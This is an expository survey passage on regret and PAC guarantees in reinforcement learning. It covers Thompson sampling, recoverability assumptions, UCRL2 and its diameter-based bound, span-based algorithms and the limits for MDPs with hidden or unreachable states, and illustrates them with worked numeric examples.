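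Every finite class can be described by laws, since each environment can serve as a single law that predicts everything. Whether a shorter description exists depends on the class. In OnlyOne, each time the optimistic agent makes an error, a law is contradicted, because the agent expected a reward of 1 and received 0. Since any deterministic agent can be wrong N − 1 times, no set of fewer than N laws can generate OnlyOne.

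## Environments in which mistakes can be undone: sublinear regret without a rate

A PAC bound can hold even in an environment with traps, but regret also counts the reward an agent loses after falling into one. An agent that tries everything can therefore keep its regret low only if the environment lets it recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues prove that if the environment allows recovery and the discounting meets mild conditions, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The environment class can be any countable set, and only the true environment needs to allow recovery. But the theorem gives no rate, and no uniform rate exists for classes this large.

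Values in this section lie between 0 and 1, and regret is undiscounted as before.

### Drawing an environment from the posterior

Leike and colleagues study an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933. The agent starts with a prior over the class and repeats three steps.

1. It draws an environment ρ at random, using the current posterior weights as probabilities.
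2. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, H(t, ε_t).
3. It updates the posterior weights and draws again.

The tolerance ε_t falls to zero over time, so that each draw eventually covers nearly all of the discounted weight.

On the two-button machines, the Bayes-optimal agent stopped pressing the right button after a failed press at step 100. A Thompson sampling agent with the same beliefs still has a chance of up to 1/102 on each draw of picking a machine on which it should press right. If the true environment is machine 101 and each draw lasts 44 steps, the agent finds the payoff after about 110 draws on average, or nearly 5,000 steps. On the dud, each failed press rules out more machines, which makes another press less likely.

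This extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues give an example with n bandits; here we take n = 1,000. In each bandit, lever 1 gives a reward of 0.95, one other lever gives 1 and the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls lever 1 and loses 0.05 per step. An agent that makes a new draw after every pull tries about 500 wrong levers on average before it finds the best one. After 1,000 steps the Bayes-optimal agent has lost 50 units and the other agent about 500. Their losses are equal after 10,000 steps, and from then on only the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing. If each draw lasts 44 steps, Thompson sampling loses 44 times as much and takes 44 times as long to catch up.

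### Why the draws become good

Leike explains why the method works by dividing the environments the agent might draw into three groups. An environment is good if its optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment. Other environments overestimate what the agent can earn, as machine 101 does when the truth is the dud. If the agent draws one of these, it earns less than predicted, which is evidence against that environment. The rest underestimate what the agent can earn, as the dud does when the truth is machine 101. Following the dud's policy doesn't reveal the error, but drawing a good environment does, because the agent then earns more than is possible in the dud. The true environment is good, and its posterior weight almost surely stays above some positive number, so the agent keeps drawing good environments.

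This argument is easy to make rigorous for deterministic environments. With random rewards, a disappointing result may be due to bad luck, and the published proof uses a different argument.

1. The posterior weights converge. From some step on, finitely many environments hold all but a fraction δ of the weight, and none of their weights ever falls below some positive number w_min.
2. By the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate. Eventually, nearly all the posterior weight is on environments that differ from the mixture by less than β·w_min² in total variation when the agent follows its own policy.
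3. The agent's own policy includes the optimal policy of every environment in the finite set. Whichever of these environments we choose, the agent draws it twice in a row with probability at least w_min². (The proof considers two draws because a horizon that starts between draws extends past the next one.) Environments that nearly agree about the agent's own policy must therefore also nearly agree about each of these optimal policies. Their values differ by less than 3β, including rewards beyond the horizon.
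4. Suppose the agent has drawn ρ. The best policy for the true environment μ is worth almost as much in ρ as in μ. In ρ, the optimal policy for ρ is worth at least as much as that. It is also worth almost as much in μ as in ρ. The two approximations cost less than 3β each, so the shortfall is below 6β.

The conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − 6δ. Since β and δ can be as small as we like, the expected shortfall goes to zero. The theorem needs no condition on how fast the horizon grows, whereas BayesExp is known to be weakly optimal only if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

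However, the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues show this with an environment in which staying at home gives a reward of ½ per step and an excursion gives none. In candidate k, the second step of the excursion leads to a better place from time step k onwards. In the true environment it never does, but the agent has to test this infinitely often because it can never rule out all the candidates. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning back after the first step of an excursion has value 0.45. The agent goes on instead, because it has committed itself to the plan for a whole horizon, and going on has value at most 0.405. Excursions become less likely over time, which is enough for optimality in mean, but each one still causes a shortfall of at least 0.045.

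Leike and colleagues expect that, under strong assumptions about the discounting, an agent could avoid this by making a new draw at every step. Leike adds that doing so would be very inefficient in practice.

### What recovery requires

An environment μ satisfies the recoverability assumption if

sup over all policies π of | E[V\*(h) when π\* acts] − E[V\*(h) when π acts] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here π\* is the optimal policy for μ, h is the history before step t, and V\*(h) is the highest value of any policy from h. The condition compares an agent that follows π\* from the start with one that behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 steps and then switches to π\*. For large t, both must have almost the same value from step t onward. On the two-button machines the difference is always zero, because no press affects later rewards. If a third button cuts the power, the difference on the dud stays at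 ½.

Whether an environment satisfies the assumption depends partly on the discounting. Suppose a machine's left button gives a reward of ½, and its jackpot button gives 1 but then stops the machine for ten steps. Each jackpot loses only 4.5 units of reward in total. But with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that switches to the best policy just after a jackpot has value 0.9^10 · ½ ≈ 0.17 instead of ½. This gap of 0.33 is the same whenever the jackpot occurs, so the machine does not satisfy the assumption. Leike and colleagues note that when the horizon does not grow, the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery over time.

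The assumption is sufficient for sublinear regret but not necessary. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero almost never takes the jackpot in the long run, and its regret is sublinear. With a discount factor of 0.3, however, the optimal policy takes the jackpot whenever it can. It earns 1 unit of reward every 11 steps instead of 5.5 units, so its regret after m steps is about 0.41m.

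A slowly growing horizon solves both problems. Leike and colleagues suggest the discount function

γ(t) = exp(−√t) / √t

The weight remaining from step t is then about 2·exp(−√t), and the horizon H(t, ε) is about 2√t · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/ε)². The published formula omits the factor 2, which does not affect the argument. For ε = 0.01, the horizon is about 940 steps at age 10,000. The ten lost steps carry about 5% of the remaining weight at that age, so the gap is 0.024. At age one million, the gap is 0.0025. Under this discount function, the jackpot is never worth taking, even at step 1.

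More generally, if the horizon grows without bound, recoverability holds for every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states. A POMDP is weakly communicating if, apart from states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does, some policy leads from any state to any other.

### From value to regret

Leike and colleagues assume that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. They prove that the agent's regret is then sublinear, or o(m), if the true environment is recoverable and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean.

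To see why, compare the agent with a rival that follows the best policy for m steps. They produce different histories, but by recoverability the best value still available is almost the same for both on average. The rival cannot do better than this value, and the agent nearly achieves it. Let d(k) be the rival's expected reward at step k minus the agent's. Then for every ε there is a step t₀, the same for all m, such that

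( γ(t)·d(t) + γ(t+1)·d(t+1) + … ) / Γ(t) < ε for every t ≥ t₀

This is a statement about discounted rewards, and regret is the plain sum of the d(k). A lemma connects the two:

d(1) + … + d(m) ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1+ε)/(1−ε)) · H(m, ε)

The agent can lose at most one unit on each of the first t₀ steps, which gives the first term. The second term is easiest to understand for a constant discount factor γ. A loss at step k enters the discounted sum for step k with weight 1 − γ, the sum for step k − 1 with weight (1 − γ)γ, and so on. These weights add to almost 1, so adding the sums for all steps counts each loss about once. Since each sum is below ε, the total loss is at most about ε per step. The last term corrects for the two ends of the period, where the counting is incomplete or includes rewards after step m. For other discount functions, the proof gives the sums different weights so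 that each loss still counts once.

If we divide the bound by m, the first and last terms go to zero as m grows, leaving ε, which can be as small as we like.

The conditions on discounting matter. If some steps had weight zero, an agent could ignore the rewards in them and still be optimal. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, as it does for weights of 1/t², the agent might infinitely often spend a fixed share of its horizon exploring, and each time forgo reward equal to a fixed share of all the reward so far.

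The converse of the theorem is false. The earlier agent that pulls the wrong lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has low regret, but its shortfall does not vanish under a constant discount factor. A single wrong pull becomes negligible if the horizon grows, so suppose instead that the agent pulls the wrong lever about √t times in a row whenever t is a power of two. Its regret over m steps is at most about 3.4√m, but under the discount function exp(−√t)/√t, its shortfall at the start of each late run is about 0.39. Regret per step still tends to zero because it averages over all the steps so far, and the horizon is a vanishing fraction of them.

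### Where the rate disappears

For m = 1,000,000 steps, ε = 0.01 and the discount function exp(−√t)/√t, the second term of the lemma's bound is at most 10,000 and the third is about 9,400. Together they are less than 2% of m. We can calculate both terms in advance, but not t₀. For Thompson sampling, t₀ must be late enough that the posterior weights have settled, the agent's predictions are accurate to within β·w_min², and recovery from mistakes in the true environment loses little value. These conditions all depend on the unknown environment, and w_min also depends on chance.

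A better proof could not remove this dependence, because no single t₀ works for the whole class. The bit-string environments are perfectly recoverable, since no action affects later rewards, but for any policy and any m, some string gives a regret of at least m/2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the lemma then implies that t₀ is above 414 for some string of 1,000 bits and above 444,000 for some string of a million bits.

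Leike and colleagues attribute the lack of a rate to "the weak assumptions we made on the environment class" and leave rates for particular classes to future work. They cite one countable family for which a rate is known. If an agent has a list of rules for turning histories into states, and at least one rule produces a weakly communicating MDP, the agent can achieve regret of order m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

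### When a Bayes-optimal agent also succeeds

A Bayes-optimal agent can inherit a regret bound from any other agent, as Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, showed in 2002. Suppose that for a lifetime of m steps, some policy has regret of at most Δ(m) in every environment of the class. Then the policy that maximises expected total reward over m steps under a prior w has regret of at most Δ(m)/w(μ) in the true environment μ. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

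w(μ) · (regret of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ)
≤ prior-weighted average of its regret over the class
≤ prior-weighted average of the other policy's regret
≤ Δ(m)

The first holds because regret is never negative, and the second because no policy has a higher average reward than the Bayes-optimal one.

On the two-button machines, the squares agent had regret of at most 1.5√m + ½. Under the earlier prior, which gives the dud a weight of ½, the Bayes-optimal policy for m steps therefore has regret of at most 3√m + 1 on the dud. On machine 1,001, whose prior weight is about one in two million, the bound exceeds m until m reaches about 9 × 10^12. For N equally likely environments, the bound is N·Δ(m). This is a finite-time guarantee, but deriving it requires first finding a policy with a finite-time regret bound.

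Each lifetime m also needs its own Bayes-optimal policy. For a single policy that runs forever, Hutter proved a version with discounted values. Leike calls it "a source of great confusion" because a later statement of it did not make clear which histories it refers to. An agent such as the Thompson sampler is near-optimal on the histories that it produces itself, so the theorem implies only that a Bayes-optimal policy would do well if it took over after such a history. When the histories are left unclear, the theorem seems to imply that a Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal whenever any agent is. That would contradict Orseau's result, since Thompson sampling succeeds in all computable environments and Bayes-optimal agents do not. To show that a Bayes-optimal agent learns on its own, we need policies that are near-optimal after the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces.

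Ergodic MDPs with a growing horizon meet this condition. Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often. At any step, a policy can ignore the past and explore from scratch, and this exploration takes up a vanishing share of a growing horizon. With a bounded horizon, the share does not vanish, and a dogmatic prior can stop the agent from exploring.

Hutter does obtain a rate for a finite class of ergodic MDPs. A policy that acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps can estimate the transition probabilities to an accuracy of about m^(−1/3), and acting on these estimates gives regret of order m^(2/3). The Bayes-optimal policy for m steps also has regret of this order. However, the constant in the bound can be very large, because random actions may rarely reach some states. For ten states, two actions and transitions with probability ½, the proof's lower bound on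 the chance of reaching a given state within nine steps is only about 4 in a million.

### Putting numbers on recovery

The recoverability assumption requires the cost of past mistakes to vanish relative to the horizon. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, instead measure this cost in units of reward, without discounting. They imagine that person A takes k actions, possibly bad ones, and then realises what the environment is, while person B has acted optimally from the beginning. An environment is value-stable if A can keep up with B from then on, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. More precisely, for every ε > 0 and after every history of k steps,

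P( A falls behind B by more than d(k, ε) + nε over the next n steps ) ≤ φ(n, ε)

where B's rewards stand for a fixed sequence with the best possible long-run average, d(k, ε)/k goes to zero, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the best average reward in all of them with probability 1. In the deterministic case, their agent acts on the first environment on its list that is consistent with its history. From time to time, it tries to achieve a higher average reward that would be possible in some other environment. Each test eventually rules out one of the two environments. The agent keeps testing after it has settled on the true environment, but the share of reward it loses this way tends to zero because it loses little in recovering from each test.

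All finite ergodic MDPs are value-stable, and so are some environments that no finite POMDP can describe. One example has an infinite row of levers, where the agent can pull the current lever, move up one place or jump back to the beginning. Some optimal policy is at most √t places along the row at step t, so an agent that has acted differently for k steps can catch up within about √k more. If the agent can move back only one place at a time, the environment may not be value-stable. For example, if the first lever always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, an agent that has moved k places away from the first lever needs k steps to return.

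This last environment still has a weaker property, which Ryabko and Hutter call "recoverable". After any finite history, the agent can still reach the same best average, measured as an upper limit. For a countable class of environments with this property, some policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, but it may fall far below that average in between.

Their counterexample shows why slow recovery is a problem. Button a always gives reward 1. In environment 0, button b always gives 0. In environment s, button b gives 2 once the agent has pressed a at least s times and has also pressed b more times in a row than it has pressed a in total. The agent can always reach this higher reward, but the number of consecutive b presses it needs grows in proportion to the number of times it has pressed a. A policy that succeeds in every environment s must keep trying such runs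 of b in environment 0. Whenever it completes one, at least half of its presses so far have been b, so its average reward is at most ½ instead of 1. If we remove environment 0 from the class, a successful policy exists, so value-stability is not a necessary condition.

The class also has to be countable. If it contains a prediction task for every infinite sequence, then for any policy there is a sequence on which the policy is wrong at every step, even though each of these environments is value-stable with d = 1.

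The theorem gives no rate because the functions d and φ can differ between environments and the list can be infinitely long. For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter prove a version that guarantees only the average reward still available after the worst possible history, which is 0 in HeavenHell.

### A bound from cheap recovery and a finite list

If the list is finite and recovery has a fixed maximum cost, a finite-time regret bound does follow. The derivation below is our own illustration. Consider N deterministic environments, including the true one, μ. Suppose that each environment ν has a best average reward g(ν) and that one constant c satisfies the following conditions in all of them:

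- after every history, some policy earns at least n·g(ν) − c over the next n steps, for every n
- from the start, no policy earns more than n·g(ν) + c in n steps

The jackpot machine above satisfies both with g = ½ and c = 5.

The agent works like the optimistic agent for deterministic lists in the previous section, but it chooses the consistent environment ν with the highest g(ν) and follows the policy from the first condition until an observation contradicts ν.

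As before, there are at most N − 1 contradictions, so there are at most N phases. Consider a phase of n steps that ends with a contradiction. Up to the last step, the rewards are those ν predicts, so they total at least (n − 1)·g(ν) − c. Because μ was also available, g(ν) is at least g(μ). The last step may give no reward, which loses at most one more unit, so the phase earns at least n·g(μ) − c − 1. A final phase without a contradiction earns at least n·g(μ) − c.

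Adding up the phases, the agent earns at least m·g(μ) − N·c − (N − 1) in m steps, and the best policy earns at most m·g(μ) + c. So

regret ≤ N·c + (N − 1) + c < N(c + 1) + c

With N = 100 and c = 10, the regret is below 1,110 whether the agent runs for a thousand steps or a billion. The agent does not need to know c. In OnlyOne, where c is 0, the middle expression equals N − 1, which no deterministic agent can improve on.

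The proof uses each assumption in a particular step. Without recovery, the comparison with g(μ) fails. In HeavenHell, N is only 2, but a wrong first action lowers the best average reward from 1 to 0. If recovery is possible but takes longer at later time steps, a phase that starts after k steps may lose d(k) instead of c. For d(k) = √k, the regret is still at most N(√m + 1) + c. For d(k) = k, the bound is larger than m, so it is useless.

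If the list is infinite, nothing limits the number of contradictions. The bit-string environments all have g = 1 and c = 0, yet they allow no uniform bound.

If the true environment is missing from the list, the agent may keep getting less reward than it could. Suppose the list contains only the dud, but the true environment is machine 1. The agent presses left forever, never observes anything that contradicts the dud, and has regret m/2.

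Finally, if rewards are random, a single observation rarely rules out an environment. An agent needs about 10,000 pulls to tell a lever that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 51% of the time, and it can lose about 100 units of reward in the process instead of one. If the success rates differ by Δ, the loss is about 1/Δ. If Δ can be arbitrarily small, the hardest case for an agent with m steps is a difference of about 1/√m, which is just too small to detect in time and leads to a loss of about √m.

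## Finite MDPs in which every state can be reached: regret bounds with explicit constants

The regret bound for a finite list of recoverable environments grows with the length N of the list. It doesn't apply to a finite MDP with unknown probabilities, which could be any of infinitely many environments. But the MDP's states repeat, so the agent can learn by counting what happens in each. If the agent can also get from every state to every other, there is a regret bound with an explicit constant, and this bound grows only in proportion to the number of states.

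For example, suppose an agent is in a row of ten rooms. In each room it can try to move left, try to move right, or pull one of two levers. A move succeeds with probability 0.45, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees which room it is in, but at first it knows nothing about what its actions do. This MDP has S = 10 states and A = 4 actions.

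### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how hard it is to get around in an MDP by a single number, the diameter:

D = the largest value, over all pairs of states s and s′, of the expected number of steps from s to s′ under the quickest policy

In the example, the longest journey is from one end of the row to the other. It takes nine successful moves, each needing 1/0.45 attempts on average, so D = 20. An MDP with a finite diameter is communicating, which for finite MDPs is the property Hutter called ergodic. HeavenHell has an infinite diameter because no policy leads from hell to heaven.

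The diameter D limits the expected loss from a mistake, because the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average and loses at most one unit of reward per step on the way.

Jaksch and colleagues measure regret as T·g minus the reward the agent receives in T steps, where g is the best long-run average reward. In expectation, this differs from the earlier definition by at most order D.

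### How UCRL2 works

Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic, like the agent of Sunehag and Hutter, but it chooses among infinitely many MDPs. It repeats four steps.

1. For each state s and action a, it takes the number N(s, a) of times it has chosen a in s, the average reward it received, and the frequency of each next state.
2. It forms the set of plausible MDPs, whose mean rewards and transition probabilities are close to these records. For the transition probabilities of a pair (s, a), the absolute differences may add up to at most √(14·S·log(2A·t/δ) / N(s, a)), where t is the current step and log is the natural logarithm. There is a similar limit for the mean reward.
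3. It finds the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, together with a policy that achieves it to within 1/√t.
4. It follows this policy until it has visited some pair as often under the current plan as in its whole life before. Then it goes back to step 1.

The plausible set is large. Suppose that by time step one million, with δ = 0.05, the agent has tried 10,000 times to move right from room 5. The limit in step 2 is then 0.51, and the optimistic MDP can shift half of this, a probability of 26%, to whichever room is best. So the set contains an MDP in which a move right from room 5 leads straight to room 10 about a quarter of the time, although the agent has never seen this happen. For a state-action pair with fewer than about 660 visits, step 2 rules out no transition probabilities.

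Jaksch and colleagues reduce step 3, a search over infinitely many MDPs, to a single planning problem by treating the choice among plausible probabilities as part of the action. The algorithm computes the best total reward over one step, then two steps, and so on. Each time, it gives as much probability as the limit allows to the state with the highest value so far, and takes that probability from the states with the lowest values.

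The doubling rule in step 4 prevents the agent from changing its plan too often. An agent that replanned after every observation might repeatedly turn back before reaching its destination. With the rule, the agent makes at most SA·log₂(8T/(SA)) plans in T steps, which is about 1,500 in the first 10^12 steps of the example.

### Where the bound comes from

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 from any initial state and for every T > 1 is at most

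34 · D · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) )

The proof rests on three observations.

- With high probability, the true MDP always stays in the plausible set. The optimistic average reward is then at least g, apart from the small planning error, so the regret is at most the amount by which the agent's reward falls short of the optimistic prediction.
- The prediction is too high only because the assumed rewards or transition probabilities are wrong. A wrong transition probability matters in proportion to the difference in value between the states it confuses, and this difference is at most D. If one state were worth more than another by a greater amount, the agent could walk from the worse state to the better one in D steps on average and miss only D units of reward.
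- Apart from logarithms, a visit to a pair with N earlier visits therefore loses at most about D·√(S/N). Over n visits this adds up to the order of D·√(S·n). The total is largest when the T steps are spread evenly over all SA pairs, which gives D·√S·√(SAT), or DS√(AT).

One factor of √S comes from estimating a distribution over S next states, and the other from the number of state-action pairs. The bound avoids the exponential dependence on S that came from covering the class with a finite list.

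### How long the guarantee stays empty

For S = 10, A = 4, D = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 13,600 · √(T · log(20T)). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only when it is below T.

| Steps T | Bound on regret | Share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 6.3 × 10^8 | 630% |
| 4.7 × 10^9 | 4.7 × 10^9 | 100% |
| 10^12 | 7.5 × 10^10 | 7.5% |

With ten rooms, four actions and one step per second, the bound rules out nothing for the first 149 years and falls to 7.5% after about 32,000 years. It is still a finite-time guarantee in the full sense, because we can compute it before the agent starts.

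UCRL2 may perform better in the rooms than this bound suggests, because the bound has to hold for the worst MDP with these values of S, A and D, and the proof uses loose constants. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only logarithmically with T if the best policy's average reward exceeds the next best by some gap. Its leading term is 34²·D²S²A·log(T)/gap. For a gap of 0.1 and T = 10^15, this is about 6.4 × 10^10, a fortieth of the other bound. But the gap and the bound's other terms depend on the unknown MDP, so we cannot compute the bound in advance unless we assume a minimum gap for the class.

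In *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Boone and Maillard (2025) derive the smallest possible factor in front of log T in the regret for each communicating MDP, among agents that do well across the whole class. Computing this factor is intractable in general, and they leave the design of an algorithm that achieves it to later work.

### What no algorithm can avoid

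Jaksch and colleagues complement their algorithm with a lower bound. For S and A of at least 10, D ≥ 20·log_A(S) and T ≥ DSA, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

0.015 · √( D · S · A · T )

in some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D.

The proof uses S/2 copies of a pair of states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Every action switches between the two states in a pair with probability 4/D, except that in one copy, one action leaves the reward-0 state with slightly higher probability. For S = A = 10, the agent has to find this action among 20 candidates. The proof makes the difference in probability so small that T steps are barely enough to detect it.

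For S = A = 10, D = 20 and T = 10^12, the theorem gives a regret of about 670,000, and the upper bound for UCRL2 is about 177,000 times as large. Most of this difference is due to the constants, which contribute a factor of nearly 2,300. The logarithm contributes 5.5, and only the remaining √(DS), about 14, concerns how regret depends on the environment. (The printed proof in fact reaches the constant 0.015 with D/4 and the number of candidates in place of D and SA, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. The order of growth is the same.)

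The lower bound also shows that a finite diameter is not enough for a uniform bound. If the class contains all communicating MDPs with ten states and ten actions, then for any T we can pick one with D = T/100. Then √(DSAT) = T, so the regret is at least a constant fraction of T. UCRL2 doesn't need to know D, but stating its guarantee in advance requires an upper bound on D.

### States that may be out of reach

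Suppose the list of states includes an eleventh room without a door. The diameter is now infinite, and UCRL2 fails. Since the agent has never been in this room, the optimistic MDP gives the room a reward of 1 at every step and lets the agent stay there forever. It also gives every action a small probability of leading there. Every policy then has a predicted average reward of 1, so what the agent has learned about the levers doesn't affect which policy it chooses.

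Such states are easy to include by accident. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. Designers usually define the state space as every combination of position and velocity within certain limits, but the car can't reach some of them. For instance, it can't be at the left-hand boundary and already moving right.

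The MDP with the eleventh room is harmless, however, if the agent can still move freely among the other ten. In a weakly communicating MDP, all states are mutually reachable except those that the agent visits only temporarily, or never, under every policy. (A sealed room in which the agent could stay forever would strictly be a separate part of the MDP, a case that Fruit and colleagues also cover.)

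For weakly communicating MDPs, the span of the optimal bias function can replace the diameter. The bias h(s) measures how much total reward an optimal agent gains or loses by starting in state s, compared with its long-run average. The span is the largest h(s) minus the smallest. Suppose the best lever is in room 10 and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and all the others give less on average. An agent that starts in room 1 needs 20 steps to get there and misses an average of 0.6 per step, so the span is 12. If every room has an equally good best lever, the span is 0, although the diameter is still 20. The span never exceeds D, and it can serve as the constant c in the earlier bound for finite lists, because it limits how much reward an agent can lose by starting in one state rather than another.

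Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari's 2009 algorithm REGAL uses the span and must be given an upper limit on it. With a limit of 20, the agent can reject an MDP in which it reaches a perfect eleventh room with probability 0.1% per step, because being in that room would be worth hundreds of units more than being outside it. But a good limit is hard to find. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) compares two MDPs whose best average rewards are ½ and ½ + ε. The span is ½ in one and can be far larger in the other, however small ε is. To estimate the span, the agent must tell them apart, and no fixed expected number of samples is enough for every ε.

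TUCRL, an algorithm by Fruit and colleagues, doesn't need this knowledge. It assumes that an action can't lead to an unvisited state once the agent has tried it more than about √(t/(SA)) times without getting there. At step one million, with eleven rooms, that is about 150 attempts. Since the threshold rises with t, the agent later reconsiders actions it had ruled out. If the agent starts among the mutually reachable states, its regret is of order √T, with a factor that depends on the diameter of only those states.

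They also prove that when some states may be unreachable, any algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret must first go through a period in which its regret grows linearly, and that the length of this period is exponential in quantities such as the size of the MDP. For example, suppose that a lever gives a reward of ½ at every step, and that a door has never opened. The door is either a dummy, or it opens with probability 1/1,000 per attempt and leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step. Each attempt forgoes the lever's ½. To keep its regret below 10·log T if the door is a dummy, the agent can make only 20·log T attempts, so it doesn't reach a thousand until T = e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. If the door is real, the agent probably spends much of this time losing ½ per step. An agent that allows itself a regret of √T makes its thousandth attempt by step 250,000.

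### Discounted bounds need no way back

Discounted PAC bounds measure the agent's performance only from its current state, so they hold for any finite MDP, including HeavenHell, without assuming that every state can be reached.

*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, the source of the four-state lower bound for MERL, also contains an upper bound. Lattimore and Hutter use a variant of UCRL that maximises discounted value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which it is more than ε below the best value from its current state is at most of order

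S·A / (ε²(1−γ)³) · log(1/δ)

up to further logarithms. Values here are unnormalised and range from 0 to 1/(1−γ). For the ten rooms with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the leading term is 4 million steps.

The third power of 1 − γ comes from confidence intervals that use the variance of the observations. In the paper's illustration, an error in estimating a transition probability p > γ is magnified by 1/(1−γ)² in the value. An interval that ignores the variance then needs about 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) visits. But the variance p(1−p) is below 1 − γ, and taking it into account reduces the number of visits by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 90% for γ = 0.9.

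The theorem assumes that each action leads to at most two possible next states and that the agent knows which two. Under this assumption, the upper bound matches Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They expect that the assumption is unnecessary, but their upper bound without it has an additional factor of about S.

Regret can also be defined using discounted values. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, sum (1−γ)·V\*(s_t) − r_t over all steps, where V\*(s_t) is the best discounted value from the agent's current state. The best bounds on this sum are of order √(SAT/(1−γ)), again without assuming reachability. But this measure can be too lenient, as Jaksch and colleagues point out for γ = 0. An agent that always pulls the better lever in room 1 then has zero expected regret, even if a lever in room 10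 gives twice the reward.

With γ = 1 − 1/T, the agent looks ahead about T steps, the length of its run, and most of this leniency disappears. In a weakly communicating MDP, (1−γ)·V\*(s) differs from g by at most (1−γ) times the span, or span/T. Over T steps, discounted and ordinary regret therefore differ by at most the span. Zamir and colleagues use this to turn discounted bounds into bounds on ordinary regret.

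### The best bounds known in 2025 and 2026

The lower bound of order √(DSAT) still stands, and the upper bounds have fallen to match it. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) takes variance into account and reaches √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. In the rooms example Γ is 2, and the factor in front of √T falls from 400 to 40. These figures and all the bounds that follow leave out constants and logarithms.

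Later algorithms achieve a regret bound of √(span·SAT), which matches the lower bound in the worst case. In the rooms, with a span of 12, the factor multiplying √T is 22. PMEVI-DT, from *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024), was the first to achieve this bound with feasible computation and without needing the span as an input. However, Zamir and colleagues calculate that a second term in its regret bound becomes negligible only after span^10·S^40·A^20 steps, which is about 7 × 10^62 for the rooms.

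Zamir and colleagues reduce this to span²·S³·A steps, or 576,000 in the example. An agent that knows the span needs only span·S³·A, or 48,000. They prove that part of this difference is unavoidable, because if the agent doesn't know the span, its regret bound must contain a term of at least span²·SA. If it does know the span, a term proportional to the span is enough.

Their bound also depends on how random the environment is. If transitions are deterministic and the agent knows the span, its regret is of order span·SA for every T. If moves between the rooms always succeed, the span is 5.4 and the regret is of order 200. The bound for finite lists would exceed 10^40, because there are 10^40 deterministic ways to connect ten rooms by four actions.

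If the environment restarts at regular intervals, the agent no longer needs to find its own way back. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a regret of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³ over K episodes, however long each episode is. The first term matches the lower bound. They assume that the agent knows the rewards, that these total at most 1 per episode, and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. For ten states and four actions, the second term is 6.4 billion, so even ignoring hidden constants, the bound is no better than the trivial bound of K until the agent has completed more than that many episodes.

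Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the limits for finite MDPs were settled only very recently, and for several major types but not all.

All these results assume a finite set of states and actions and transition probabilities that don't change. Jaksch and colleagues relax the last assumption. They show that if the MDP changes ℓ − 1 times and the agent restarts UCRL2 on a suitable schedule, its regret is at most 65·ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·DS·√(A·log(T/δ)). This bound is sublinear for a fixed number of changes, but it exceeds T if the environment can change at every step. No sublinear bound is possible in that case, because the bit-string environments are single-state MDPs whose rewards can change at every step.

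The agent must also observe the state. If two rooms look alike but have different levers, N(s, a) counts visits to both, and the recorded frequencies depend on how the agent has divided its time between them.

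## Environments with hidden state: what the observations must reveal

UCRL2 works because the agent observes its current state and can count what happens there. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), there are still finitely many states, and the probabilities of what happens next still depend only on the current state and action, but the agent receives only an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. POMDPs are therefore more general than MDPs but less general than environments that can depend on the history in arbitrary ways.

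An agent that knows the transition and observation probabilities can summarise its history as a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given that history. The belief contains all the information in the history that matters for the future. But an agent that hasn't yet learned these probabilities can't calculate its belief, so it can't tell which belief each of its records corresponds to.

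In the worst case, hidden state makes learning exponentially slow, as the combination lock showed. A small diameter doesn't prevent this. In a lock with 20 presses, an informed agent can get from any state to any other within about 40 steps, by finishing one attempt and starting the next. The uninformed agent fails because it can't see where its presses have taken it.

### Forgetting the starting point

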